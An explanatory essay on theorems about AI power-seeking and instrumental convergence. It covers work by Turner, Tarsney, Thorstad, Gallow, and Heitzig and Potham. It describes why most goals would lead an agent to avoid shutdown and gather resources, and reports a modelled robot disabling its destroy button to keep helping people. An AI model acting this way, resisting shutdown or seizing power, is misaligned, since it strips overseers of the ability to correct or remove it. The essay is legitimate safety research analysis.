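Gains and losses of power depend on values in the same way. Turner's *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated posts about why some events seem like a big deal, draws a related distinction between value impact and objective impact. A change has value impact if it matters only to agents with particular values. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a great deal to commuters who are late for work but hardly at all to other people. The sun exploding would have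 objective impact for someone on Earth, because it "matters to almost any agent in your shoes".

An impact is objective here if it matters for nearly all goals, but it can still depend on where an agent is. For example, an alien on a distant planet would lose nothing if our sun exploded. Impact also depends on expectations. We expect the sun to survive tomorrow, so its survival has no impact on us, but learning that it would survive would be a big deal to people who had grown up expecting it to explode.

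Closing the road from A to *y* harms only agents who wanted *y*. If the agent can no longer reach either *x* or *y*, the loss affects every goal that made A worth having. A measure that weights all goals equally registers both changes, but it will tend to miss a loss that is serious for a few goals and irrelevant to the rest. Burning a family's photographs barely affects an agent with a randomly chosen goal, but for the family it may be worse than losing a month's income, which would reduce their ability to do nearly everything.

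### Whose goals should count

An observer who wants to predict an unknown AI system should weight each goal by the probability that the system has it. Turner and colleagues describe their goal distribution as beliefs about which reward function an agent will optimise. For example, an observer might know where a company plans to deploy an agent but not exactly how its developers will shape the rewards. If the observer thinks that training has an 80% chance of producing an agent that wants *z*, the best forecast is that the agent will go to B, even though A keeps more options open. An observer who knows the goal for certain does not need to average over goals, because the agent's ability to achieve that one goal from each position is enough to predict where it will go.

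The uniform random rewards in the worked example represent ignorance, as the equal probabilities of the 1,000 goals did. They are a poor model of the goals anyone would build or train into a system. A paperclip maker values two states about equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, but with independent random rewards, moving one speck of dust could turn the best state into the worst. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good one.

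The AI system's probable goals are the wrong weights for judging what people stand to lose. Suppose *x* and *y* are two ways people might like to live, and *z* is a world full of paperclips. Weighted by what a paperclip maker probably wants, moving humanity from A to B raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8. Weighted by what people want, the same move takes away nearly everything. The weights should come from people's goals, though it isn't obvious which ones. If only current goals count, someone who has given up hope of travelling loses nothing when the borders close. If every conceivable goal counts equally, the choice of wallpapers again outweighs the operation. A middle option is to count the goals that people have or could reasonably come to have, but listing them requires a judgement about human life that no formula can provide.

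A rough list of goals may still be useful for some purposes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a method called attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for its task and penalizes it for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other goals. The hope is that an agent that can still pursue many goals will be able to pursue the correct one once its designers have worked out what it is. For instance, a factory robot that spills paint makes it harder to achieve the many objectives that require a clean floor. In small simulated worlds, the method made agents more cautious even when the other goals were randomly generated and so contained no information about what the designers wanted.

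Random goals are a reasonable substitute for the correct one if damage affects most goals at once, as spilled paint or broken machinery does. They give much less protection to things that few goals depend on, such as photographs. The penalty also depends on what the agent can do, so it may miss abilities that people lose and the agent keeps. For example, an agent that locked people out of the only workshop and kept the key could still make anything there.

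### Measuring what people can do

Two recent papers measure people's power directly, as part of a proposal for AI systems whose objective is to preserve and increase it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could effectively achieve. A goal in their model is an event the person might want to happen, such as reaching a certain place. With the settings they recommend, a person's power in bits is

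*W* = log₂ Σ *p*(*g*)²,

where the sum is over all the person's possible goals and *p*(*g*) is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if they pursued it. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits.

Squaring the probabilities gives more credit for reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can reach each outcome with a probability of at most 1/2, so the score is log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

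The probabilities allow for habits, mistakes and wrong beliefs about what other people will do, as Turner and colleagues' variant does for imperfect agents. More options can therefore reduce a person's power. Suppose a person wants one item on a menu of *k* items, and their chance of picking it is *e*³ / (*e*³ + *k* − 1). With 19 items they succeed about 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 1,000 items they succeed about 2% of the time and have −1.4 bits. A system that maximised empowerment would offer as many items as it could, whereas one that maximised this measure would stop at about 19.

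Heitzig and Potham count possible goals rather than current ones, because people's preferences change and cannot be inferred with certainty from their behaviour. They tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was and counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Opening the door helped with any goal on the far side, so the robot did not need to know which one the person had. The test involved one simulated person and only goals about location, and did not cover someone who would rather keep the door locked.

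Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from a set of conditions. One is that a goal the person cannot achieve adds nothing to their power. Another is that every state of the world must satisfy at least one goal on the list of possible goals. A third, which they call neutrality, requires the measure to depend only on how achievable the goals are, not on which goals they are. An operation and a wallpaper therefore count the same if both are on the list. Values influence the formula less than they would if each goal had its own weight, but they still determine which goals are on the list.

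The paper mentions the alternative of replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by the system's changing beliefs about what people want. If the system believes there is an 80% chance that a person wants *z*, the order of A and B reverses. The plain sum gives A 1 bit and B 0 bits, while the weighted average gives A −2.3 bits and B −0.3 bits. A system with such firm beliefs would act more like an assistant that tries to satisfy particular wishes, but it would also do more damage if its beliefs were wrong. The paper also warns that a badly chosen set of goals could produce wishful thinking.

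Adding up the power of several people requires another judgement. Under the 2025 paper's preferred setting, if one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gain to another person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for the loss. Two people with 1 bit each count as better off than a pair with 10 bits and 0 bits, even though the second pair has five times the total. Heitzig and Potham concede that such a strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

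A system that pursued such a measure might also refuse to let people remove it. The 2026 paper analyses a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which the robot can disable. The robot favours actions that raise people's power but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press either button too often, or its help makes too large a difference to them. The model counts destroying the robot as one of the goals, but the lost help usually outweighs it. People who cared more about being able to remove the robot than about its help would have to give that goal more weight than the neutrality condition allows.

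## Proofs that most goals favour keeping options open

Position B had more POWER than position A when 80% of the weight was on *z*. If the 80% had been on *x* or *y*, which an agent could reach only from A, A would have had more. Two of the three ways of placing the weight therefore favour A. Turner and colleagues generalise this result by proving that, in suitably structured environments, at least as many ways of reassigning any goal's rewards favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. They prove this both for POWER and for which action is best. The result about actions is more directly relevant to what an agent will do.

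### Three final states

Suppose a robot must end up in one of three states and remain there forever. It can shut down, or it can stay on and finish in room A or room B. Its goal depends only on the final state and gives the three states rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six possible goals.

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
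| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

Two assignments make shutdown best and four make survival best. None of them rewards the robot for survival itself. In those four cases, the robot stays on because it has to be on to reach either room.

The same count works for any number of states. If survival gives access to *k* final states, there are (*k* + 1)! ways to assign *k* + 1 different rewards, and *k*! of them give shutdown the highest. The share that favours shutdown is

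*k*! / (*k* + 1)! = 1 / (*k* + 1).

This is also the probability that shutdown is best if the rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, since every ordering is then equally likely. The probability is 1/3 with two survival states and 1/100 with 99.

Room A is also best in only two of the six cases, so shutdown is best as often as any other single final state. Survival is better in more cases because it lets the robot choose between two final states.

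### Options as lists of visits

Most agents pass through many states and collect rewards on the way. To cover such agents, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how often the agent would visit each state, counting a visit *t* steps away as *γ*ᵗ of a visit. A robot that starts in room A and stays there for ever makes 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *γ*) visits to A, which is 10 if *γ* = 0.9. If it alternates between the rooms instead, it makes about 5.3 visits to A and 4.7 to B. The value of a policy is then

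value = Σ visits(*s*) × *R*(*s*),

where the sum is over all states. The visits depend only on the environment and the policy, and the rewards depend only on the goal. An agent's options at a state are the lists of visits that its policies can produce from there. After shutdown there is only one such list, because every policy leaves the robot off.

One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some states in pairs turns every list in the smaller set into a list in the larger one. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent at a junction can go left or right and cannot return. Each direction leads to two connected states. On the left, the agent can stay in one of them but must leave the other on the next step. On the right, it can stay in either. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right turns every option on the left into an option on the right. The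 right also has an option that the left lacks, because the agent can stay in the counterpart of the state it must leave on the left.

The proof that going right is usually better uses the same swap. If a reward function makes left strictly better, we can exchange the rewards of the places on the left with those of their counterparts on the right. The agent can then earn at least as much on the right as it used to earn on the left, and no more on the left than it used to earn on the right. Right is therefore strictly better under the new reward function. The exchange always turns different reward functions into different ones, so at least as many favour right as favour left.

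### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote among all the reward functions that can be made by rearranging a given reward function's rewards among the states. In the robot example, there are six votes if the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, but only three if they are 1, 0 and 0. "Most" means that the action with more options never loses the vote, whichever reward function supplies the rewards, though it may tie, as it does when every state has the same reward. If one of the extra options is the single best option under some reward function, the action wins outright for some starting reward functions.

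The theorem applies even if an observer knows exactly which reward function an agent has. It then concerns reshuffled versions of that function, most of which may favour survival even though the function itself favours shutdown. The observer could also start with a probability distribution over goals, in which case the theorem concerns reshuffled versions of that distribution. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, reshuffling leaves the distribution unchanged, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary probability claim that the action with more options is at least as likely to be best.

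### Environments where the proof works

The requirement for an exact copy is hard to satisfy. Turner and colleagues prove another theorem for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the state, or repeating cycle of states, in which such an agent finally settles affects that average. If one part of the environment contains a copy of the final states and cycles available in another, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger part.

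These agents therefore tend not to stay for ever in any particular state if they could settle in others. A robot may pass through the centre of a room or pause there, but under most reward functions it will not stay there permanently. The robot cannot leave shutdown, however, so to avoid staying off for ever it must avoid being off at all. The same argument applies to the video game Pac-Man. If the player is next to a ghost, moving into it leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though hardly any resemble the game's normal scoring.

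The action that leads to more POWER is not always the best one. Suppose a traveller can go to an inn or straight to a crossroads. The crossroads leads to two villages where the traveller could settle. From the inn, the traveller can either settle there or continue to the crossroads. With independent rewards between 0 and 1 and *γ* close to 1, the inn has a POWER of about 3/4, because it gives access to three places to settle, while the crossroads has about 2/3. But going to the inn is best only if it is the best of the three places, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise it is a detour. Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same figures to show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

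The results cover environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in. Irregular chance events can break the symmetry the proofs require. Turner and colleagues expect similar tendencies in more realistic settings, and conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but they prove neither. Their theorems also do not establish when seeking POWER would take power from people.

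### How far ahead the agent looks

Most advantages of staying on come later, so they matter little to an agent that discounts the future heavily. Suppose the robot can shut down now or enter a corridor, and from the corridor it must go on to one of *k* rooms and stay there. All the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. On average, the best of *k* rooms has a reward of *k* / (*k* + 1), and the corridor has a reward of 1/2 for one step. The probability that shutdown is best works out as

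1 − [(1 − *γ*) × 1/2 + *γ* × *k* / (*k* + 1)].

| *γ* | Shutdown best, 2 rooms | Shutdown best, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 6% |
| close to 1 | 33% | 1% |

With *γ* = 0, the robot compares only the off state and the corridor, so the number of rooms beyond makes no difference. If the rooms were one step away, even this robot would prefer one of them in most cases. Extra options therefore affect an agent's choice only if it looks far enough ahead to include them.

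### Goals about whole histories

All these results assume that rewards are assigned to states. A goal could instead depend on an agent's whole history of actions and observations. In that case, the tendency for most goals to favour keeping options open can disappear.

Suppose a program controls a robot by sending three commands. The first switches the robot off or leaves it on. The second and third each move it one step left or right, but do nothing if it is off. There are eight sequences of commands, and half begin by switching the robot off. If the goal gives each sequence an independent random score, the best sequence is as likely to begin by switching the robot off as by leaving it on.

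The result depends on what the goal scores, even when the robot and the commands stay the same. Suppose the goal scores only what the program observes. If the robot is off, neither later command changes the observations, so there is one possible record, compared with four if the robot is on. Shutdown is then best with probability 1/5. If the goal scores only the robot's final condition, the robot can end up switched off, at the left, at the right or back in the middle, so the probability is 1/4.

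Goals over complete histories are so flexible that any behaviour is best for some of them. A goal could give the highest score to the history in which a robot twitches at random for a year. Turner agreed that picking such goals at random might not lead to universal strategies, but he thought the goals people actually specify have more structure. Rewards usually add up over time and depend on what an agent observes, so a method of earning them tends to work repeatedly, and an agent that stays on can keep using it. He suggested that if simpler goals are given more weight, those that favour gaining power might still make up most of the total. That would restore the tendency, but only with an assumption about which goals are likely.

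### Agents that do not find the best plan

Real agents rarely find the best policy, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument does not require them to. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and chooses outcomes with probabilities that depend on it. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single fixed reshuffling turns every setting that makes it favour the first set into one that makes it favour the second.

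Sometimes *n* different reshufflings each turn a setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second, and the settings they produce never coincide. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among the variants of any starting setting, at least *n* times as many then favour the second set as favour the first. In their example, Pac-Man can die immediately, eat an apple or eat a cherry. If death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the apple's makes the apple best, and swapping it with the cherry's makes the cherry best. So *n* is 2, and at least twice as many utility functions favour survival as favour death. This answers the question, left open by the earlier paper, of whether more such symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency.

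A satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough, is also retargetable. Suppose the robot with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 picks at random between the two states that score at least 2. Shutdown scores 1 in two of the six assignments, and the robot then never chooses it. In the other four, it shuts down half the time. Averaged over all six assignments, the probability of shutdown is

(2 × 0 + 4 × 1/2) / 6 = 1/3,

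exactly as for the robot that always picks the best state. Any procedure that responds only to the scores, and not to which state has them, gives the same average. Even a robot that always picked the worst state would shut down in a third of the cases. Asking an agent to settle for "good enough" therefore does not remove the tendency.

The argument assumes that the agent can bring about the outcome it selects. A program that presses random buttons in Pac-Man soon runs into a ghost, but one that picked an ending of the game at random and played well enough to reach it would usually have to survive for some time. Training can fail for a similar reason. If only two actions out of a trillion lead to an outcome, a learning program will almost certainly never try them, so rewarding that outcome will not steer the program toward it.

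Some procedures cannot be redirected, such as one that takes the same action whatever its utility function. Turner suggested imitating people as a more useful example, because an imitator stays close to what people do. But designers want AI systems that they can direct to many tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli argue that this flexibility can produce the tendency. They also speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect.

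### A theorem about resources

In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled resources directly, without counting reassigned rewards. Thorstad notes that nearly all the other theorems of this kind build on the model of Turner and colleagues. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the world into regions. The agent's actions in one region can use up or produce resources, and it can use what it gains there in other regions. Each region has a separate score under the agent's goal, and the total score is their sum.

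Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one of the regions. If it can extract more resources there than it uses up in doing so, and the surplus would improve its score elsewhere, then leaving the region alone cannot be part of its best plan. A paperclip maker that is indifferent to a forest will cut it down if the timber is worth more to it than the resources needed to fell the trees. The model deals with resources directly, while the other theorems are connected to them only by conjecture. But the model assumes that the agent is indifferent to the region, and this indifference is what makes the agent dangerous to the forest.

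### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that counting states can support the opposite conclusion just as easily. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those available outside, and most reward functions favour entering it.

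Suppose we replace shutdown in the three-state example with 98 dream states and keep rooms A and B. With independent random rewards, the probability that one of the dream states is best is 98%, compared with 33% for shutdown in the original example. A dreaming robot is as harmless to people as one that is shut down.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same and value them accordingly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but argues that it abandons the argument from counting states, because if a thousand dream states can count as one, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from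 the fact that shutdown is a single state.

The second answer seems right. A defender can argue that dream states should count as one for goals about the outside world. Moving from one imaginary sheep to the next does not change the number of paperclips or diamonds, so neither the paperclip maker nor the diamond maker has reason to prefer one dream state to another. Running a factory does change the number, so the differences between options outside Dreamland matter to them.

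With this reply, one can still predict that many agents would avoid shutdown, but the reply assumes something about what agents want. A goal about the agent's own internal experiences might favour Dreamland after all. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, which correctly implies that most reassigned rewards favour Dreamland when most of the states are there. But the count depends on how one divides up the states, as the scores of positions A and B did, so anyone who uses the theorem to forecast what an AI system will do must first justify the division.

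Dreamland might also be less safe in practice than in the model, where an agent that has entered can enjoy its states forever. A real computer counting sheep would need electricity, and people could unplug it, so an agent that wanted to stay in Dreamland would have reason to secure its power supply before going in.

### Reassigned goals and the actual goal

Thorstad also objects that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. In one of his examples, an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but this agent shuts itself down.

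He considers the reply that such an agent is lucky, since slightly different training could have given it one of the other arrangements. In response, he compares the agent to a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make robbery the better choice, but that does not mean the person could easily have become a robber. If the person could also commit blackmail or murder, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four acts would make a crime the best choice. Nobody would conclude from this that the person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

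Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that designers try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to specify one that avoids bad kinds of power-seeking. Turner later argued that, before looking at further evidence, designers are more likely to have gotten a design wrong if there are more ways to get it wrong.

Thorstad's objection rules out treating 1 / (*k* + 1) as the probability that a trained system will accept shutdown, because training does not shuffle rewards at random. But the comparison with the old lady assumes an upbringing that worked, and people disagree about whether training will work equally well on AI systems. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system trained on reasonably good data to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. The theorems give no reason to think he is wrong, because they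 do not model learning.

A better reply starts from the mistakes that training actually makes. The agent that came to value keys instead of chests acquired a goal similar to the intended one, rather than a random rearrangement of it, and it would still need to stay switched on to collect its keys. If most of the mistaken goals that training produces require an agent to keep doing something, then most of them favour survival. But the evidence for this would come from examining those goals, and counting every possible rearrangement would add little.

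### Turner's later reservations

In the abstract of his thesis, Turner (2022) concluded from the theorems that a deployed agent would very probably resist correction, since most of an agent's possible goals conflict with people's. He has since become much more doubtful about applying the theorems to trained networks.

His main reservation is that a reward function is not the same as a goal. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, the reward determines how the training program adjusts the network. As Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote, this does not ensure that the network will try to earn reward in new situations. It may learn some other goal, or a set of habits that can't usefully be described as a goal. A proof about most reward functions therefore does not by itself prove anything about most trained networks. Turner later said that the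 paper on optimal policies strongly encouraged readers to confuse reward functions with goals, and he added warnings to it. He said the paper with Tadepalli encouraged this confusion less.

Turner also changed his mind about studying optimal policies. Another alignment researcher had told him that the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find. The researcher also thought that the goals networks learn might be very different from a random sample of reward functions. Turner at first defended his approach as a simplified starting point. After years of further work, he said that the researcher had been right and that ignoring the advice had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using their own utility function.

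He also doubts other arguments that rely on counting. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he criticised prominent ones about deceptive AI systems. Rejecting those arguments does not refute the theorems about options, which are separate.

Researchers could at least test whether a training method is retargetable by training agents in a simulated environment with many different reward functions and checking whether the agents pursue a different outcome when the reward is moved to it. If they don't, the theorem about retargetable procedures gives no reason to expect power-seeking from that method. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because agents that are easy to redirect among the rooms of a simulated house may be unable to find, or even represent, real-world outcomes that require a lot of power.

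## How much can be predicted when an agent's goals are unknown

The proofs about reassigned rewards describe agents that collect rewards as they move between states. Tarsney tried to assume less about both the goal and the environment. His agent faces a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends at one of a fixed list of outcomes. The agent has a utility function that scores each outcome between 0 and 1, and it always follows the plan with the highest expected score. Tarsney asks which branch an observer should expect the agent to choose if the observer knows nothing more about its utility function.

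He finds that, for most goals, an agent prefers a position that plainly offers more power than another. But many positions offer different kinds of power, and an observer can't predict a choice between those without knowing something about the agent's goal.

### A randomly generated goal

The random process that generates the agent's goal in Tarsney's model must meet three conditions:

- It treats all outcomes alike, so exchanging the scores of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
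- It rules nothing out, so every range of possible scores has some chance of occurring.
- It has no chance of giving every outcome the same score, since an agent that scored everything equally would have no goal.

Tarsney does not assume that the scores are uniform or independent, because someone who knew nothing about the goal would have no grounds for either assumption.

Suppose a rule ranks some positions above others, and an agent must choose between two positions that the rule ranks. Tarsney defines three forms of convergence. The rule is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every random process that meets the three conditions, not only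 for uniform scores.

### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney uses "lottery" to mean a list of the probabilities of all the outcomes. An agent's position determines which lotteries it can bring about, and the agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of them. He gives four definitions of "wider".

| Ranking | What the higher position must offer | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|---|
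| Inclusion | Every lottery the lower position offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the lower position offers, with room to shift its probabilities a little in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

An example with three outcomes, *x*, *y* and *z*, shows the difference between inclusion and interiority. Suppose an agent in a small workshop can pick any one outcome and give it a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With a reliable electricity supply, it could raise the outcome it picks to 80% and leave 10% for each of the others. Electricity here is an all-purpose resource, because it helps equally with all three outcomes. The supply raises the agent's expected score by

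0.15 × (2 × best score − the sum of the other two scores).

This is positive unless all three scores are equal, so every agent with a goal wants the electricity. In Tarsney's terms, the position with electricity ranks higher by interiority.

Suppose the agent could instead acquire a machine that raises the chance of *x* to 80% but does nothing for *y* or *z*. Having the machine ranks higher by inclusion, because the agent can leave it idle and do whatever it could do before, but it does not rank higher by interiority. The machine helps agents that like *x* best or nearly as much as their favourite, and the rest have no use for it. If the scores are independent and uniform, it helps about 42% of agents. The other 58% are indifferent, and if they decide by tossing a coin, about 71% of all agents take the machine. If taking it had even a slight downside, the 58% would refuse it.

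Such results may seem too obvious to need proof. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that if power means an ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then power is useful by definition, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would make a sacrifice or take a risk for more power. Suppose an agent that tries to get the electricity might fail and end up with an outcome it scores at 0. An agent that scores one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would accept a risk of failure of up to 37.5%. One that scores two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 would accept up to about 17%, because it already does fairly well in the workshop. Every agent with a goal would accept some risk to get the electricity, but many would accept none to get the machine.

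Several strategies on Bostrom's list roughly fit these definitions. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery its destruction would have produced, so survival offers at least as much. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power can resemble the electricity supply. Tarsney acknowledges that these comparisons are idealised. Real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so an agent will rarely, if ever, face two options where one includes everything the other offers.

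### Relabelling the outcomes

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal might think that its power should depend only on how many outcomes it can bring about and how reliably, not on which ones. Under Tarsney's two permuted rankings, which follow this idea, one position is more powerful than another if swapping some outcomes' labels would make its set of lotteries include the other's. An agent that can reach *x* or *y* then has more power than one that can reach only *z*.

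Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for *x*, *y* and *z*. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is the upper lottery with *x* and *y* swapped, and the second is an extra option, so going down offers more power. But an agent goes up if it prefers *x* to *y* and down if it prefers *y* to *x*, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra option makes *y* even more likely, so it is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

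Permuted interiority excludes such cases by requiring the available lotteries to extend in every direction around the relabelled ones. Suppose one position offers a single lottery that gives *z* 80% and *x* and *y* 10% each. In the other position, an agent can have *x* for certain, *y* for certain, an even chance of *x* and *z*, or any mixture of these. Only an agent that likes *z* best could prefer the first position, and not all such agents would. At least two thirds of agents therefore choose the second, whichever permitted process generated their goals. The ranking is not absolutely convergent because some agents still prefer the first.

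The robot choosing between shutdown and two rooms satisfies only permuted inclusion. It can randomize between the two rooms in any proportion, but it can't add a small probability of being off. It therefore doesn't satisfy interiority, which requires being able to vary the probabilities in every direction. Most agents still avoid shutdown in this example, but in general permuted inclusion guarantees no more than even odds.

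### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking of every possible position is even weakly convergent. With three outcomes, the proof compares a veto with a boost. The veto lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The boost lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

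Suppose an agent scores one outcome at 0 and the other two at 1. With the veto, it rules out the bad outcome and gets an expected score of 1. With the boost, it gets 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses the veto. Another agent scores one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. Its expected score is 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the boost, so it chooses the boost.

A random process can generate either kind of goal with each of the three outcomes equally likely to be an agent's exception. Agents will nearly always choose the veto if nearly all the generated goals are of the first kind, and the boost if nearly all are of the second. A complete ranking must place the veto above, below or level with the boost, and each of these placements is wrong for some permitted process.

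Measuring power by a single number does not help predict an agent's choice. One measure that Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. The veto scores 0.69 on this measure and the boost 0.65, but agents that like only one outcome still choose the boost.

To predict whether the agent will choose the veto or the boost, an observer needs to know where its middle score falls between its best and worst, but not which outcome it likes best. If the agent scores its best outcome at 1, its worst at 0 and the remaining one at *m*, the veto gives an expected score of (1 + *m*) / 2 and the boost gives 3/5 + *m*/5. The agent therefore chooses the veto if *m* is more than 1/3. With independent uniform scores, this happens two thirds of the time.

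Tarsney describes the two kinds of agent as easy and hard to please. An easily pleased agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, so it mainly wants the power to prevent the few bad ones. A system whose only goal was to prevent nuclear accidents might be like this. An agent that is hard to please finds most outcomes nearly worthless, so it wants the power to bring about the few good ones. The paperclip maker would be hard to please if it cared only about turning most of the solar system into paperclips.

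### Absolute power

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty. It would not have to choose between a veto and a boost, because it could do everything either one allows. No agent has this much power, and Tarsney notes that it may be impossible in principle. But small changes in the available probabilities make only small differences to expected scores, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. For example, it might let an agent bring about any one of three outcomes with a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the other two.

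| Position | Agent that dislikes one outcome | Agent that likes only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1 | 0.5 |
| Boost | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Nearly absolute power | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Absolute power | 1 | 1 |

Nearly absolute power is better than the boost for both agents, and much better than the veto for the agent that likes only one outcome. That agent would give up the veto for a gamble on nearly absolute power even if the gamble had a 48% chance of leaving it with the worst outcome. The agent that dislikes one outcome would not give up the veto, since the veto already gives it everything it wants. Tarsney likewise expects absolute or nearly absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it.

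He concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about some possible futures than others. If one AI system became so capable that it had a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, an observer could predict a lot about its behavior without knowing its goal. But future systems might instead live among many others of comparable strength, as people do now. Even the most powerful people today cannot hope for near-absolute power, and seeking more power is usually risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. An agent in such a world would mostly choose between different kinds of limited power, and an observer who didn't know its goal could predict much less about its choices. The theory's usefulness for forecasting therefore depends partly on how far one system could get ahead of everyone else, which is a question about technology and politics.

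### Goals that take in the route as well as the result

Gallow also imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion, partly because he describes outcomes in more detail. In the workshop example, *x* is the same outcome whether or not the agent used the electricity supply. Gallow argues that real outcomes include how they came about. A system that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to disempower humanity, and a model shouldn't exclude that preference from the start.

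If an outcome includes how the agent reached it, then reaching *x* with electricity and reaching *x* without it are different outcomes. An agent that acquires an electricity supply can then no longer reach every outcome it could have reached without one, so neither inclusion nor interiority applies to the choice of whether to acquire it.

Gallow makes three assumptions about what the observer believes:

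- The agent's desires are expected to be equally well satisfied by every outcome.
- Each outcome is as likely to exceed that expected level by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes some outcomes gives no information about how much it likes the others.

These assumptions exclude the goals in the veto example. For example, an agent that likes exactly one outcome in three violates the third assumption, because learning which outcome it likes reveals that it dislikes the other two. Gallow's stronger assumptions let him calculate probabilities where Tarsney can't. If an agent has only two complete plans, it is equally likely to prefer either. If it has *n* options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. So an observer who makes these assumptions could never be sure whether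 an agent would seek power.

### Three biases

Some options are still more likely than others to be best. Gallow finds three such biases.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. To measure this, he adds the assumption that the agent's desires follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve, for every outcome. The spread of an act's expected score is then proportional to

√(Σ *P*(*w*)²),

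where *P*(*w*) is the probability of outcome *w* if the agent performs the act. An act with a certain outcome has a value of 1, one with two equally likely outcomes about 0.71, and one with four equally likely outcomes 0.5. If an agent can choose between three such acts, with no outcomes in common, the probabilities that each is best are about 38%, 33% and 29%. An act with many possible outcomes has an expected score that averages over good and bad ones, so it is seldom the best option. It is seldom the worst either.

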